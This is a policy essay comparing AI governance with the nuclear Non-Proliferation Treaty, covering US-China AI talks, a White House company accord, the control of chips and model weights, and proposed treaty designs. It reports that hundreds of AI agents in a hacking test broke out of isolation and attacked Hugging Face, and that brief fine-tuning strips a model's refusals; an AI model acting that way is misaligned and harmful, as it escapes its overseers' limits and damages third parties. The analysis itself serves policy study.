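In AI the gaps are a matter of months. The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many standard tests into one index of capability. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier it had put open-weight models about three months behind the best models of any kind. The two estimates need not match because they cover different models. Meta, an American company, published the weights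 of its strongest models for several years. Both estimates predate most of this year's releases.

An index of this kind probably understates the leaders' advantage. It measures when a follower matches an earlier score, but not how many copies of the model the follower can run. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending American export limits at the time, but even a much smaller gap would matter. Companies also keep some of their strongest models to themselves, which outsiders cannot easily score. Followers can also raise their scores by training on a leading model's answers or by preparing for the particular tests.

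AI developers that trail the leaders can still be dangerous. If a model released this spring could help someone attack a power grid, an equally capable model released next winter could too, no matter how far ahead the leaders were by then.

The United States showed the Soviet ambassador a draft treaty in April 1963, and governments signed the NPT in July 1968. Only one more state tested a bomb in those five years. The same period would span nine of Epoch's seven-month lags, so if negotiations over AI took as long, they would produce a rule about abilities that many companies had long since acquired. The ranking of countries has been much steadier, with the United States and China in the top two places throughout, so a slow negotiation could still end with the same two governments taking part.

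The treaty's drafters could also draw a clear line between states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 and those that had not. AI models improve gradually, and no single event marks the point at which a developer has a dangerous one. An AI treaty would have to define a threshold, and any threshold based on current models would soon be out of date.

### Companies own the models

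In 1966 the American and Soviet governments owned the weapons they were negotiating about. William Foster could offer to give up NATO's joint fleet because it was a US government project. American and Chinese officials are now discussing AI products that mostly belong to companies.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of AI companies with the US president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. She grants that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic cannot kill huge numbers of people in half an hour, but each can decide to release a model that others may later use to harm millions. Many Americans are uneasy about the president's sole authority, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Gibbons thinks the nuclear comparison usefully draws attention to this concentration of power but misleads policymakers in other ways.

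Bessent has treated AI companies as responsible for their own conduct. In July, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. After talks with Chinese officials in September, Bessent blamed OpenAI's managers for the attack and said that AI developers could slow down at any time, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. On that view, the companies decide the pace of development, and Washington would have little to offer Beijing on it.

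Private ownership does not rule out a treaty. Inspectors visit reactors owned by electricity companies under the NPT and commercial chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments signed both treaties first and then bound their companies by law, and Congress could do the same for AI. Trump told Fox News after the November summit that he was open to "reasonable" rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". Beijing could probably act faster, since it already requires companies to register public chatbots with its regulator. A Chinese negotiator might therefore reasonably ask whether an American promise would bind American AI companies.

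### Disagreement about the danger

Dean Rusk and Andrei Gromyko already agreed on what a nuclear bomb could do. The people who lead in AI disagree about how dangerous it is, even within the same country. At the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements". Days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay warning that people could hardly expect to control a system a thousand times more capable than they are. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced development and a ban on superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports all three views.

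China's government has stated that "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the government worries about the security of the ruling party as well as about war. "Control" may therefore also include control over what AI tells Chinese citizens, which Washington would not want to help with.

No event has settled these disagreements as Hiroshima settled what an atomic bomb does to a city. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects military AI to make fatal mistakes until "a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He told VOA that analysts still lack concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. His prediction fits Robichaud's account, in which the nuclear taboo also followed a disaster.

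### Mutual vulnerability and the incidents of 2026

Boudreaux and colleagues at the RAND Corporation compare the Baruch Plan of 1946 with the NPT. Their comparison implies that a ban on newcomers could suit both leading powers only once each was vulnerable to the other and knew it, so having few leaders was not enough.

Much of what officials say about AI today resembles the nuclear debate of 1946. "We must stay ahead," Bessent told CNBC in November. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's new name for AI. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. A government that expects one side to win has little reason to accept a rule that would leave it in second place or, if it is ahead, to stop before it has won.

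AI could also harm both countries even if neither used it against the other. The Hugging Face attack is the clearest example so far. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test took part in the attack, although their developer had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

The attack did influence what officials and companies wrote. The White House accord commits its signatories to ensuring that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Bessent said he wanted American and Chinese negotiators to agree on how to handle runaway agents and hostile non-state groups. That is closer to the thinking of the 1960s, when Washington and Moscow worried about third parties as well as each other.

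There is less evidence that the two governments share this fear. An American company's agents had attacked another American company, so Chinese leaders could regard the episode as a rival's embarrassment. American officials have also treated the danger as a reason to compete. Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. If each government responds to the risk by trying to go faster, the incidents will strengthen the rivalry at least as much as the case for a rule.

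But equality may not be necessary for a rule that demands as little as Articles I and II. Neither the United States nor China would lose its place in the race by accepting a duty to warn the other about runaway agents. An agreement to slow down would demand much more, and the argument of Boudreaux and colleagues is much stronger in that case.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which gave the two governments one understanding to build on. On 20 September 2026 Bessent met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed a regular dialogue on AI. China's commerce ministry describes the meeting as the first round of that dialogue, held as part of the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first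 dialogue on AI* (2026).

Trump and Xi confirmed the arrangement in Washington a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text each government published. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese text is nearly identical but uses "AI" instead of "SI". Neither government committed to any limits.

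In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share methods for testing models and the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, it was still unclear how serious an incident had to be to warrant an alert, who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a company may be the first to know about an incident and may not want to tell even its own government.

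On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". According to VOA, neither government put this in a written statement after the talks. They have also not explained how the agreement would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. The word "major" could leave many military actions outside the limit on autonomy, and a human who approves a machine's recommendation in a few seconds is still involved.

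Officials scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). Neither government had published a result by early December. Trump and Xi expect to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

Lonergan classes the September agreement as a set of confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental war. She does not count any of this as arms control, because the agreement includes no limits, verification or enforcement. The closest Cold War equivalent is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. It restricted no weapons. Three years later, a working group met and wrote the core of the NPT. The hotline did not cause that success, but the sequence shows that rivals can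 set up a modest channel before they agree on a rule.

Attaching the AI talks to trade policy puts them under Bessent and He, who both have direct access to their presidents. But it also means that a quarrel over tariffs or chips could halt the talks. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, and the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips again three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

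The two militaries also have their own channels. Their working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and in Shenzhen the presidents agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A joint plan might be a first step towards the shared idea of stability that Boudreaux and colleagues think an AI agreement needs. However, the plan does not yet exist, and "strategic stability" here describes the whole relationship.

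### The accord between Trump and the companies

The White House accord fills a single page. Each company undertakes to do four things:

1. monitor its models during training and use, especially for abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemical threats;
2. give an internal team the job of checking that this monitoring works;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess it as well;
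4. have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump described it as "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the government does not appoint the auditor and that the companies have no common method of testing. The companies promise to meet regularly to develop standards. The signatories also accept that, as the technology changes, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

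On 3 December officials held a follow-up meeting with the companies and agreed deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to have an internal team and an external auditor by the end of the year, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. These deadlines are more precise than anything the nuclear powers accepted in the NPT's disarmament article, but a company that misses one faces no penalty beyond bad publicity.

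The nuclear powers used the NPT to impose inspections on other states while exempting themselves. Under the accord, the AI companies have instead accepted checks on their own models and asked nothing of anyone else. This makes the accord fairer, but it does nothing about developers that have not signed, and it lets the companies build whatever they like as long as they monitor it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

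Washington may still go further. In June Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most capable models before release. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes both steps. The group's report could recommend legislation, although Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

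### Promises about pace

Some of the companies' leaders have argued that the whole industry should slow down. On 12 September Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", as the news agency ANI reported. A few days later Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

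Two companies have promised to admit evaluators, but none has agreed with its rivals to limit the pace of development. Any company that holds back alone loses business, the same obstacle nuclear exporters faced before they had a common list. Governments could enforce that list, but AI companies have no such authority over one another, and American competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to hold back their products. They would probably need the government's permission, and Bessent answered that they can slow down whenever they like. Chinese developers, which would gain ground if only the Americans slowed, have made no matching promise.

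### How near this comes to 1966

| | Who takes part | What they have produced | Binding? | What the leaders themselves must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working group of 1966 | Six American and Soviet officials | Wording for Articles I and II | Yes, once in the treaty | Not pass on nuclear weapons |
| AI dialogue and incident channel | US and Chinese governments | Two parallel announcements | No | Talk, and warn of incidents |
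| Shenzhen understanding | Trump and Xi | An American account of the conversation | No | Keep humans involved in major military action |
| White House accord | Trump and six companies | One page and some deadlines | No | Monitor models and hire auditors |
| Statements on pace | Heads of AI companies | An essay and public replies | No | Admit outside evaluators, at two companies |

The dialogue between Bessent and He comes closest, because it brings together the two governments whose agreement would matter most and lets them talk in private. But Foster and Roshchin began with two rival drafts and a shared wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. American and Chinese officials have no draft to argue about, and they have not said that they want a rule for other countries. Their talks are about where Washington and Moscow's were in 1963.

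Five fierce competitors signed the accord together, which shows that rival companies can agree on a written text when its terms require little of them. But only one government signed it, and that government has not made the terms law.

Premise 6 is therefore right that few actors lead in AI, but whether they could agree is unproven. Two governments could negotiate for nearly all the companies at the frontier, but they would first have to decide that they want to. The most likely early rule is one that requires little sacrifice from either, such as a duty to report runaway systems. Trump and Xi could agree to that while still racing each other, much as the superpowers kept building missiles after signing the NPT.

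## Why software that can be copied is harder to control than nuclear material

Trump and Xi could agree to warn each other about runaway AI systems without controlling access to anything. Keeping dangerous models away from everyone else would be harder. The NPT could aim to keep bombs from spreading because governments could control fissile material. Premise 7 is that AI also depends on something governments can control about as well as fissile material. The two candidates are the chips that train and run models, and the weights that training produces.

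### Fissile material, chips and weights

| | Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Does use consume it? | Yes, in a bomb or a reactor | No, though chips wear out and become outdated | No |
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes at declared plants, with difficulty at hidden ones | Yes in large data centres, hardly in small numbers | No |
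| Who makes it? | Plants in roughly fifteen countries | Mostly one company, TSMC in Taiwan | About a dozen companies at or near the frontier, many more behind them |
| Can a government get it back? | Yes, by shipping it out or diluting it | Yes, if it can find the chips | Only while the developer holds every copy |
| Does it have civilian uses? | Yes, mostly below weapons grade | Yes, most uses | Yes, most uses |

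Chips resemble fissile material in some ways, and have even fewer producers. TSMC depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the chips. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in the magazine Persuasion that this narrow supply chain would let governments enforce a ban on superintelligence. He adds that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates.

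By that standard an AI data centre is much easier to find than a small centrifuge plant. But inspectors can use dust from an enrichment plant to learn what it has been making, while a satellite image of a data centre doesn't show whether the computers inside are training anything, or what.

Model weights are much harder to control than nuclear material, mainly because a thief can copy them without reducing what the owner has, whereas stolen plutonium is missing from the owner's stock. Size explains less of the difference. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, but eight kilograms of plutonium is also small, about the size of a large orange.

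### After a release or a theft

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and learns a few days later that the model gives good advice on attacking water systems. The developer can delete the file from its website, but everyone who downloaded it still has a complete working model, and some will have posted it elsewhere. Programs such as Ollama and LM Studio can run compressed versions of many models on an ordinary computer with no connection to the developer, so the developer cannot see what people do with the model or correct their copies. A licence may forbid misuse, but to enforce it the developer would first have to find out who was breaking it.

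Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a short round of further training, called fine-tuning, can undo this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes experiments in which Qi and colleagues broke a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. The UK's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough.

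Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks that restricting open weights misses the real weakness, because Qi and colleagues also broke the safeguards of a closed model through OpenAI's paid customization service. Both kinds of model do share this weakness, but OpenAI can inspect the examples that a customer submits, close the account or withdraw the model. The publisher of an open-weight model can do none of these things.

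Theft of a company's model weights is hard to notice because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original. Nuclear-style accounting would show nothing missing, so the company has to catch the copying as it happens, for example by watching for very large transfers.

Governments would also struggle to reverse the spread of model weights by agreement. Inspectors could check South Africa's disarmament against its records of nuclear material. A government that promised to delete a stolen model could delete one copy in front of witnesses and keep another, and inspectors would have no comparable records to help them find it.

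### Learning from another model's answers

A rival can get part of a model's ability without its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model to give similar answers, a method called distillation. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples for less than $500, then spent less than $100 training a small model from Meta on them. In a blind comparison, they preferred the small model's answers to the OpenAI model's about half the time.

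That result made the copy look better than it was. Later in 2023, a group at Berkeley found that models trained this way picked up the stronger model's style better than its knowledge. Distillation therefore narrows the gap but may not close it, and a follower must start with a fairly good model of its own.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is a leak with no real nuclear equivalent. An AI company's customers can use the answers they buy to train a model, whereas an electricity company's customers cannot extract plutonium from the power they buy. The AI company can ban distillation in its terms and limit how much one account may ask, but it cannot stop selling answers, since that is its business.

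### A limit on computing that loosens with time

If governments can't control weights after a release, they could try to control who trains dangerous models in the first place. A treaty might forbid training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP without permission, for example. The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, then

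computing needed after *t* years = computing needed now ÷ *gᵗ*

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated, from language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the computing needed to train a model to a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent range of five to fourteen months. This means the computing needed falls by a factor of nearly 3 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. The table applies these rates to a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and adds a fast case of 6 times a year, just outside Epoch's range.

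| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after four years | Chips needed for a 100-day run | Time until the need falls below 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | Never |
| 1.8 times | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 2,800 | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 2.1 years |
| 6 times | 8 × 10²² | 22 | 1.3 years |

The chip numbers are for Nvidia's H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Faster chips would reduce the numbers further. In four years, a project that now needs one of the world's larger data centres would need a single room at the middle rate and three servers at the fast rate.

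The last column uses the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and puts extra duties on its developer. At the middle rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fall below that threshold in about two years.

These figures could be too high or too low. Epoch measured how well models predict text, not how well they help someone build a weapon. Some improvements may work only at large scale, and the easy ones may run out. On the other hand, a follower that distils a stronger model can skip part of the work, and Epoch's data end before most developers began training models to reason at length. Stanford's AI Index, which Gomes cites, found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Prices also reflect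 competition, so this is only indirect evidence about training.

A fixed compute limit also becomes less restrictive for developers who obey it. If training efficiency triples every year, a developer who stays at exactly 10²⁶ FLOP will, after four years, be able to train a model that would take about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP today.

Better design can reduce the plutonium needed for a bomb only so far, because a chain reaction requires a certain amount whoever builds it. If the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium had shrunk at the same rate as the computing in the middle row, it would have fallen from 8 kilograms to about 100 grams in four years.

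*Making* fissile material did become easier, however. Centrifuges use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older gas diffusion plants, which is one reason a secret plant is so hard to find today. But that change took decades, and the amount of material inspectors look for has stayed the same.

A regulator could lower the limit each year to keep up. At the middle rate, it would have to cut the limit by two-thirds annually. After four years, a rule that at first bound only a handful of laboratories would cover anyone with a few hundred of today's best chips, including universities and medium-sized companies.

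### The objections of Horowitz and Kahn

In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, give three reasons why they think the whole framework is mistaken.

One argument is that people use AI much more widely than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It may make it easier for a country to develop weapons, but so would having more people with physics doctorates, which nobody regulates as weapons.

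They also argue that AI has no input that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others cannot get without them. Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, Chinese companies have strong reasons to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them, so export controls work only for a time.

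Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is that states gain from AI differently than from nuclear weapons. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other governments treat its owner, so the gain depends mainly on having one at all. AI is more like engines or electricity, where the benefit grows with quality and quantity and no single acquisition changes everything. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception, but call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

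This last point helps the case for control in one way. If value depends on being ahead, a government that copies last year's model has not caught up, and a leak harms those in the lead less than the loss of a bomb would. This reasoning applies only to competition between states, because last year's model may be good enough for someone who wants to cause one disaster.

Their essay's discussion of that danger is now dated. In June 2025 they wrote that it was uncertain whether AI could really help unskilled people obtain weapons of mass destruction. That question is still hard to settle, but in April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. General Joshua Rudd, head of the National Security Agency, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, according to Persuasion.

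Foreign Affairs published a similar critique in September 2026, available in Russian on the Azerbaijani news site Minval. It repeats the points about tracking and general use, and adds that the private companies building AI face commercial pressure and move faster than governments can write rules. A Romanian summary, Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, explains that governments can track and count the materials for a bomb, but people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

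The essay also argues that the nuclear order may not deserve its reputation. In October 1962 a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at the American navy off Cuba. During the same crisis an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters that escorted it home carried nuclear weapons. If luck prevented nuclear war, copying the institutions of the period would not reproduce the result. This is a fair warning, but it applies more to the rules between nuclear powers than to the NPT, which was meant to limit their number.

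### What spread in the nuclear age and what stayed scarce

Defenders of the comparison can answer that nuclear knowledge could never be kept from others either. At a United Nations conference in Geneva in 1955, scientists published the chemistry for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and India's first reprocessing plant used it. From 1964 to 1967, an American weapons laboratory had a few young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. The spread of this knowledge did not make the NPT useless, because nobody can build a bomb from a design without the nuclear material.

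On this view, published algorithms are like nuclear physics, and chips are like plutonium. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept this part of the analogy but reject most of the rest. An advanced model needs finite physical inputs, and few actors have enough of them. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's computing power in AI clusters and China about 15 per cent. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions that offer the necessary chips.

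The reply works for training but not for weights, which are the finished product of the scarce input rather than a design. In that respect they are much like a bomb core, except that anyone can copy them. Someone who receives weights can skip training, whereas someone who receives a nuclear design must still build an enrichment plant.

Running a model at scale still takes hardware. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes about thirteen H100 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. A terrorist group or a university could afford that. Running a hundred thousand copies at once, to attack another country's networks or speed up a government's own research, would take a data centre large enough to see by satellite. Control over chips can therefore limit how much a government does with a copied model, but it hardly limits what a small group does with one or two copies.

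Chips also differ from fissile material in that a large number of slower ones can still train a good model, though this takes more time and electricity, whereas no quantity of natural uranium will explode. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025 despite American limits on the chips it could buy.

The two sides also disagree about how clearly peaceful uses can be separated from dangerous ones. Klyman and Piliero see "hard lines" between civil and military nuclear activity but none in AI, where a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone make a nerve agent. Röhrlich disagrees about nuclear activity. She points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line lay, and that governments drew it through long technical and political negotiation.

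Japan and France built reprocessing plants to make reactor fuel, although Klyman and Piliero treat reprocessing as a step with no peaceful purpose. The IAEA classes uranium as highly enriched if it contains at least 20 per cent uranium-235. Experts chose that threshold, since uranium's behaviour does not change abruptly at 20 per cent.

Negotiators could choose 20 per cent enrichment as a threshold because uranium enrichment can be measured. No instrument gives a comparable reading of how dangerous an AI model is. The obvious substitute is the number of calculations used to train the model, counted in FLOP, but this measures the effort of making the model, not what it can do. Röhrlich's argument shows that the lack of a natural line is no reason to give up on AI rules, but not that a line would stay in the right place once drawn.

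### Smuggled chips

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The smugglers falsified shipping papers to hide where the chips were going.

Critics of export controls can point out that chips leak from even a narrow supply chain, because they are small and hard for a seller to track after the first sale. Buyers can also get around the controls without smuggling, for example by renting computing from a cloud company abroad. They can then download the weights of the model they train without ever possessing a chip.

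The harm from smuggled chips depends on how many get through. At roughly $30,000 each, $160 million buys about 5,300 chips, which in 100 days could do a little under a fifth of the computation needed to train a 10²⁶ FLOP model. A comparable leak of fissile material would be a catastrophe, because 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium is enough for a bomb, however much is secured elsewhere. Chip controls can tolerate some smuggling and still keep a rival well behind.

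That tolerance shrinks as efficiency improves. If efficiency triples each year, the same 5,300 chips could train an equally capable model in about two months by the second year. The Justice Department's figure also covers only one network that it caught, and nobody knows how much the others moved.

The evidence on smuggling supports Horowitz and Kahn's view that export controls delay access to a technology, which is roughly what nuclear export controls did. Pakistan needed more than ten years to get around them. A company that can buy weaker chips, rent stronger ones and wait for better algorithms would probably need much less time.

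### The model that Washington switched off

In June 2026 the US government tried to control a model directly. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, went to a small number of approved users such as cybersecurity specialists. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that three days later the company announced a government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The article calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

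Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on both models, as Chow (2026) writes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* for the South China Morning Post. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only minor, already known weaknesses. The company had no quick way to sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

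Anthropic objected that a narrow flaw was no reason for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people", according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. The company warned that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases across the industry. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the order and the models were available again. Zafar (2026) writes in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government never explained the controls, which followed a Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

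The best evidence so far that governments can control AI is a single order that took two of the world's strongest models out of use almost at once, which no government has managed with a nuclear programme. It worked because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled. A model that customers use over the internet is like reactor fuel from a foreign supplier, who can stop the deliveries. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the order would not have stopped anyone who had already downloaded them from running the models.

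The order also cut off the American customers it was supposed to spare, and it had no effect on answers that users had collected in the first three days. It lasted less than three weeks, perhaps because it hurt an American company and its customers. Nuclear exporters also lost sales when they refused to supply a reprocessing plant, but they did not have to cut off their own power stations.

Foreign governments may have learned from it too. Gomes argues that when a few countries control access to AI and offer no supervised alternative, users turn to unsupervised ones, such as smuggled chips, offshore providers and open-weight models. His evidence is uneven. One source is a survey in which 69 per cent of organizations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools, and the behaviour of office workers is a poor guide to what a ministry will do. But a ministry that lost Fable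 5 overnight would have good reason to want a model that Washington could not switch off, and open weights are the cheapest way to get one. India reacted in a similar way when Canada withdrew its nuclear help in the 1970s.

Premise 7 therefore depends on when a government acts. Before a developer trains a model, governments have some control through chips, though less each year. While the weights stay on the developer's servers, a government with authority over that developer has a great deal of control, and other governments have almost none. After a release or a theft, no government can do much except limit how many copies people can run. The NPT's negotiators had no such deadline, because a state that acquired plutonium in secret could not hand out copies of it.

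## AI agreements designed on the nuclear model

According to the argument from precedent, the few actors leading in AI should set norms for it now. Researchers and campaigners have already drafted such norms, some as full treaties. Comparing five designs shows how much of the NPT an AI agreement could reuse. All five rely to some extent on governments controlling chips, which gets harder as algorithms improve.

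### Five designs

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement based on Article III of the NPT, which forbids nuclear exports without safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safety standards for training frontier models and check that governments enforce them. Members would sell large quantities of the newest AI chips only to countries that passed. A country that failed could change its rules and try again.

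The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe made a similar proposal in his 2024 essay *Chips for Peace*. The title recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civil nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's proposal, the United States and its allies would regulate their own frontier developers and share the benefits of safe AI with other countries. They would rely mainly on chip export controls to stop non-members from undercutting these promises.

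Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, describe a regime they call NPT+. A few major powers would keep the technology, prevent others from developing it, and agree on norms for using it. They would compensate the excluded countries with economic help and access to finished models over the internet.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. Its non-proliferation section aims to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile regimes. Governments would track high-end chips, license their export, help companies protect model weights from theft and require safeguards against misuse. The paper proposes policies for national governments and contains no treaty text.

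The most complete text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone. The treaty bans superintelligence for all parties, along with any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP that regulators have used to mark the frontier. The drafters admit they are not policymakers and do not know international law well.

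| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | NPT+ | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Chip exporters and buyers that join | The United States, its allies and later members | Leaders and everyone else, under different rules | Chip sellers and AI companies, through national law | All parties, under the same limits |
| What do they give up? | Unregulated frontier training; sales to countries that fail | Unregulated frontier development | Leaders: some uses. Others: frontier AI | Unlicensed chip exports | Large training runs, some research, unmonitored chip clusters |
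| What do they receive? | The newest chips | A share of AI's benefits | Leaders: their lead. Others: economic help, access to models | Less risk of misuse | Monitored chips; less risk of superintelligence |
| Who or what checks? | International agency, chip registry, audits | National regulators | Mainly export controls | Chip tracking | International agency, with inspectors on site |
| What follows a breach? | Chip sales stop | Loss of chips | Export controls and other pressure | Prosecution; sabotage of a rival's dangerous project | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force |
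| How does one leave or amend it? | No clause | No clause | No clause | A government changes its own law | 12 months' notice and surrender of chips; amendment only if no party objects |

### A ban, a privilege and a condition

These designs contain three kinds of rule, each with a nuclear counterpart. A ban that applies to everyone resembles the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons. A permanent privilege for a few resembles Articles I and II of the NPT. Conditional access resembles the export rule in Article III.

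Of the five proposals, only NPT+ reserves a privilege for a few, copying the inequality that non-nuclear states have resented since 1968. The draft treaty's ban applies to everyone. The Secure Chips Agreement and Chips for Peace offer access on conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* is closest to these two because a licensing officer judges each buyer, but the supplier alone sets the terms.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. In their view, non-proliferation combined with norms of use is the only multilateral approach with a strong historical precedent. A ban on everyone, including the United States and China, would therefore have no clear precedent.

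*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the protocol that bans blinding laser weapons. The protocol shows that governments can ban a weapon before armies adopt it. It is only a partial precedent, because an army that gives up blinding lasers has many other ways to disable a soldier, while superintelligence has no ready substitute.

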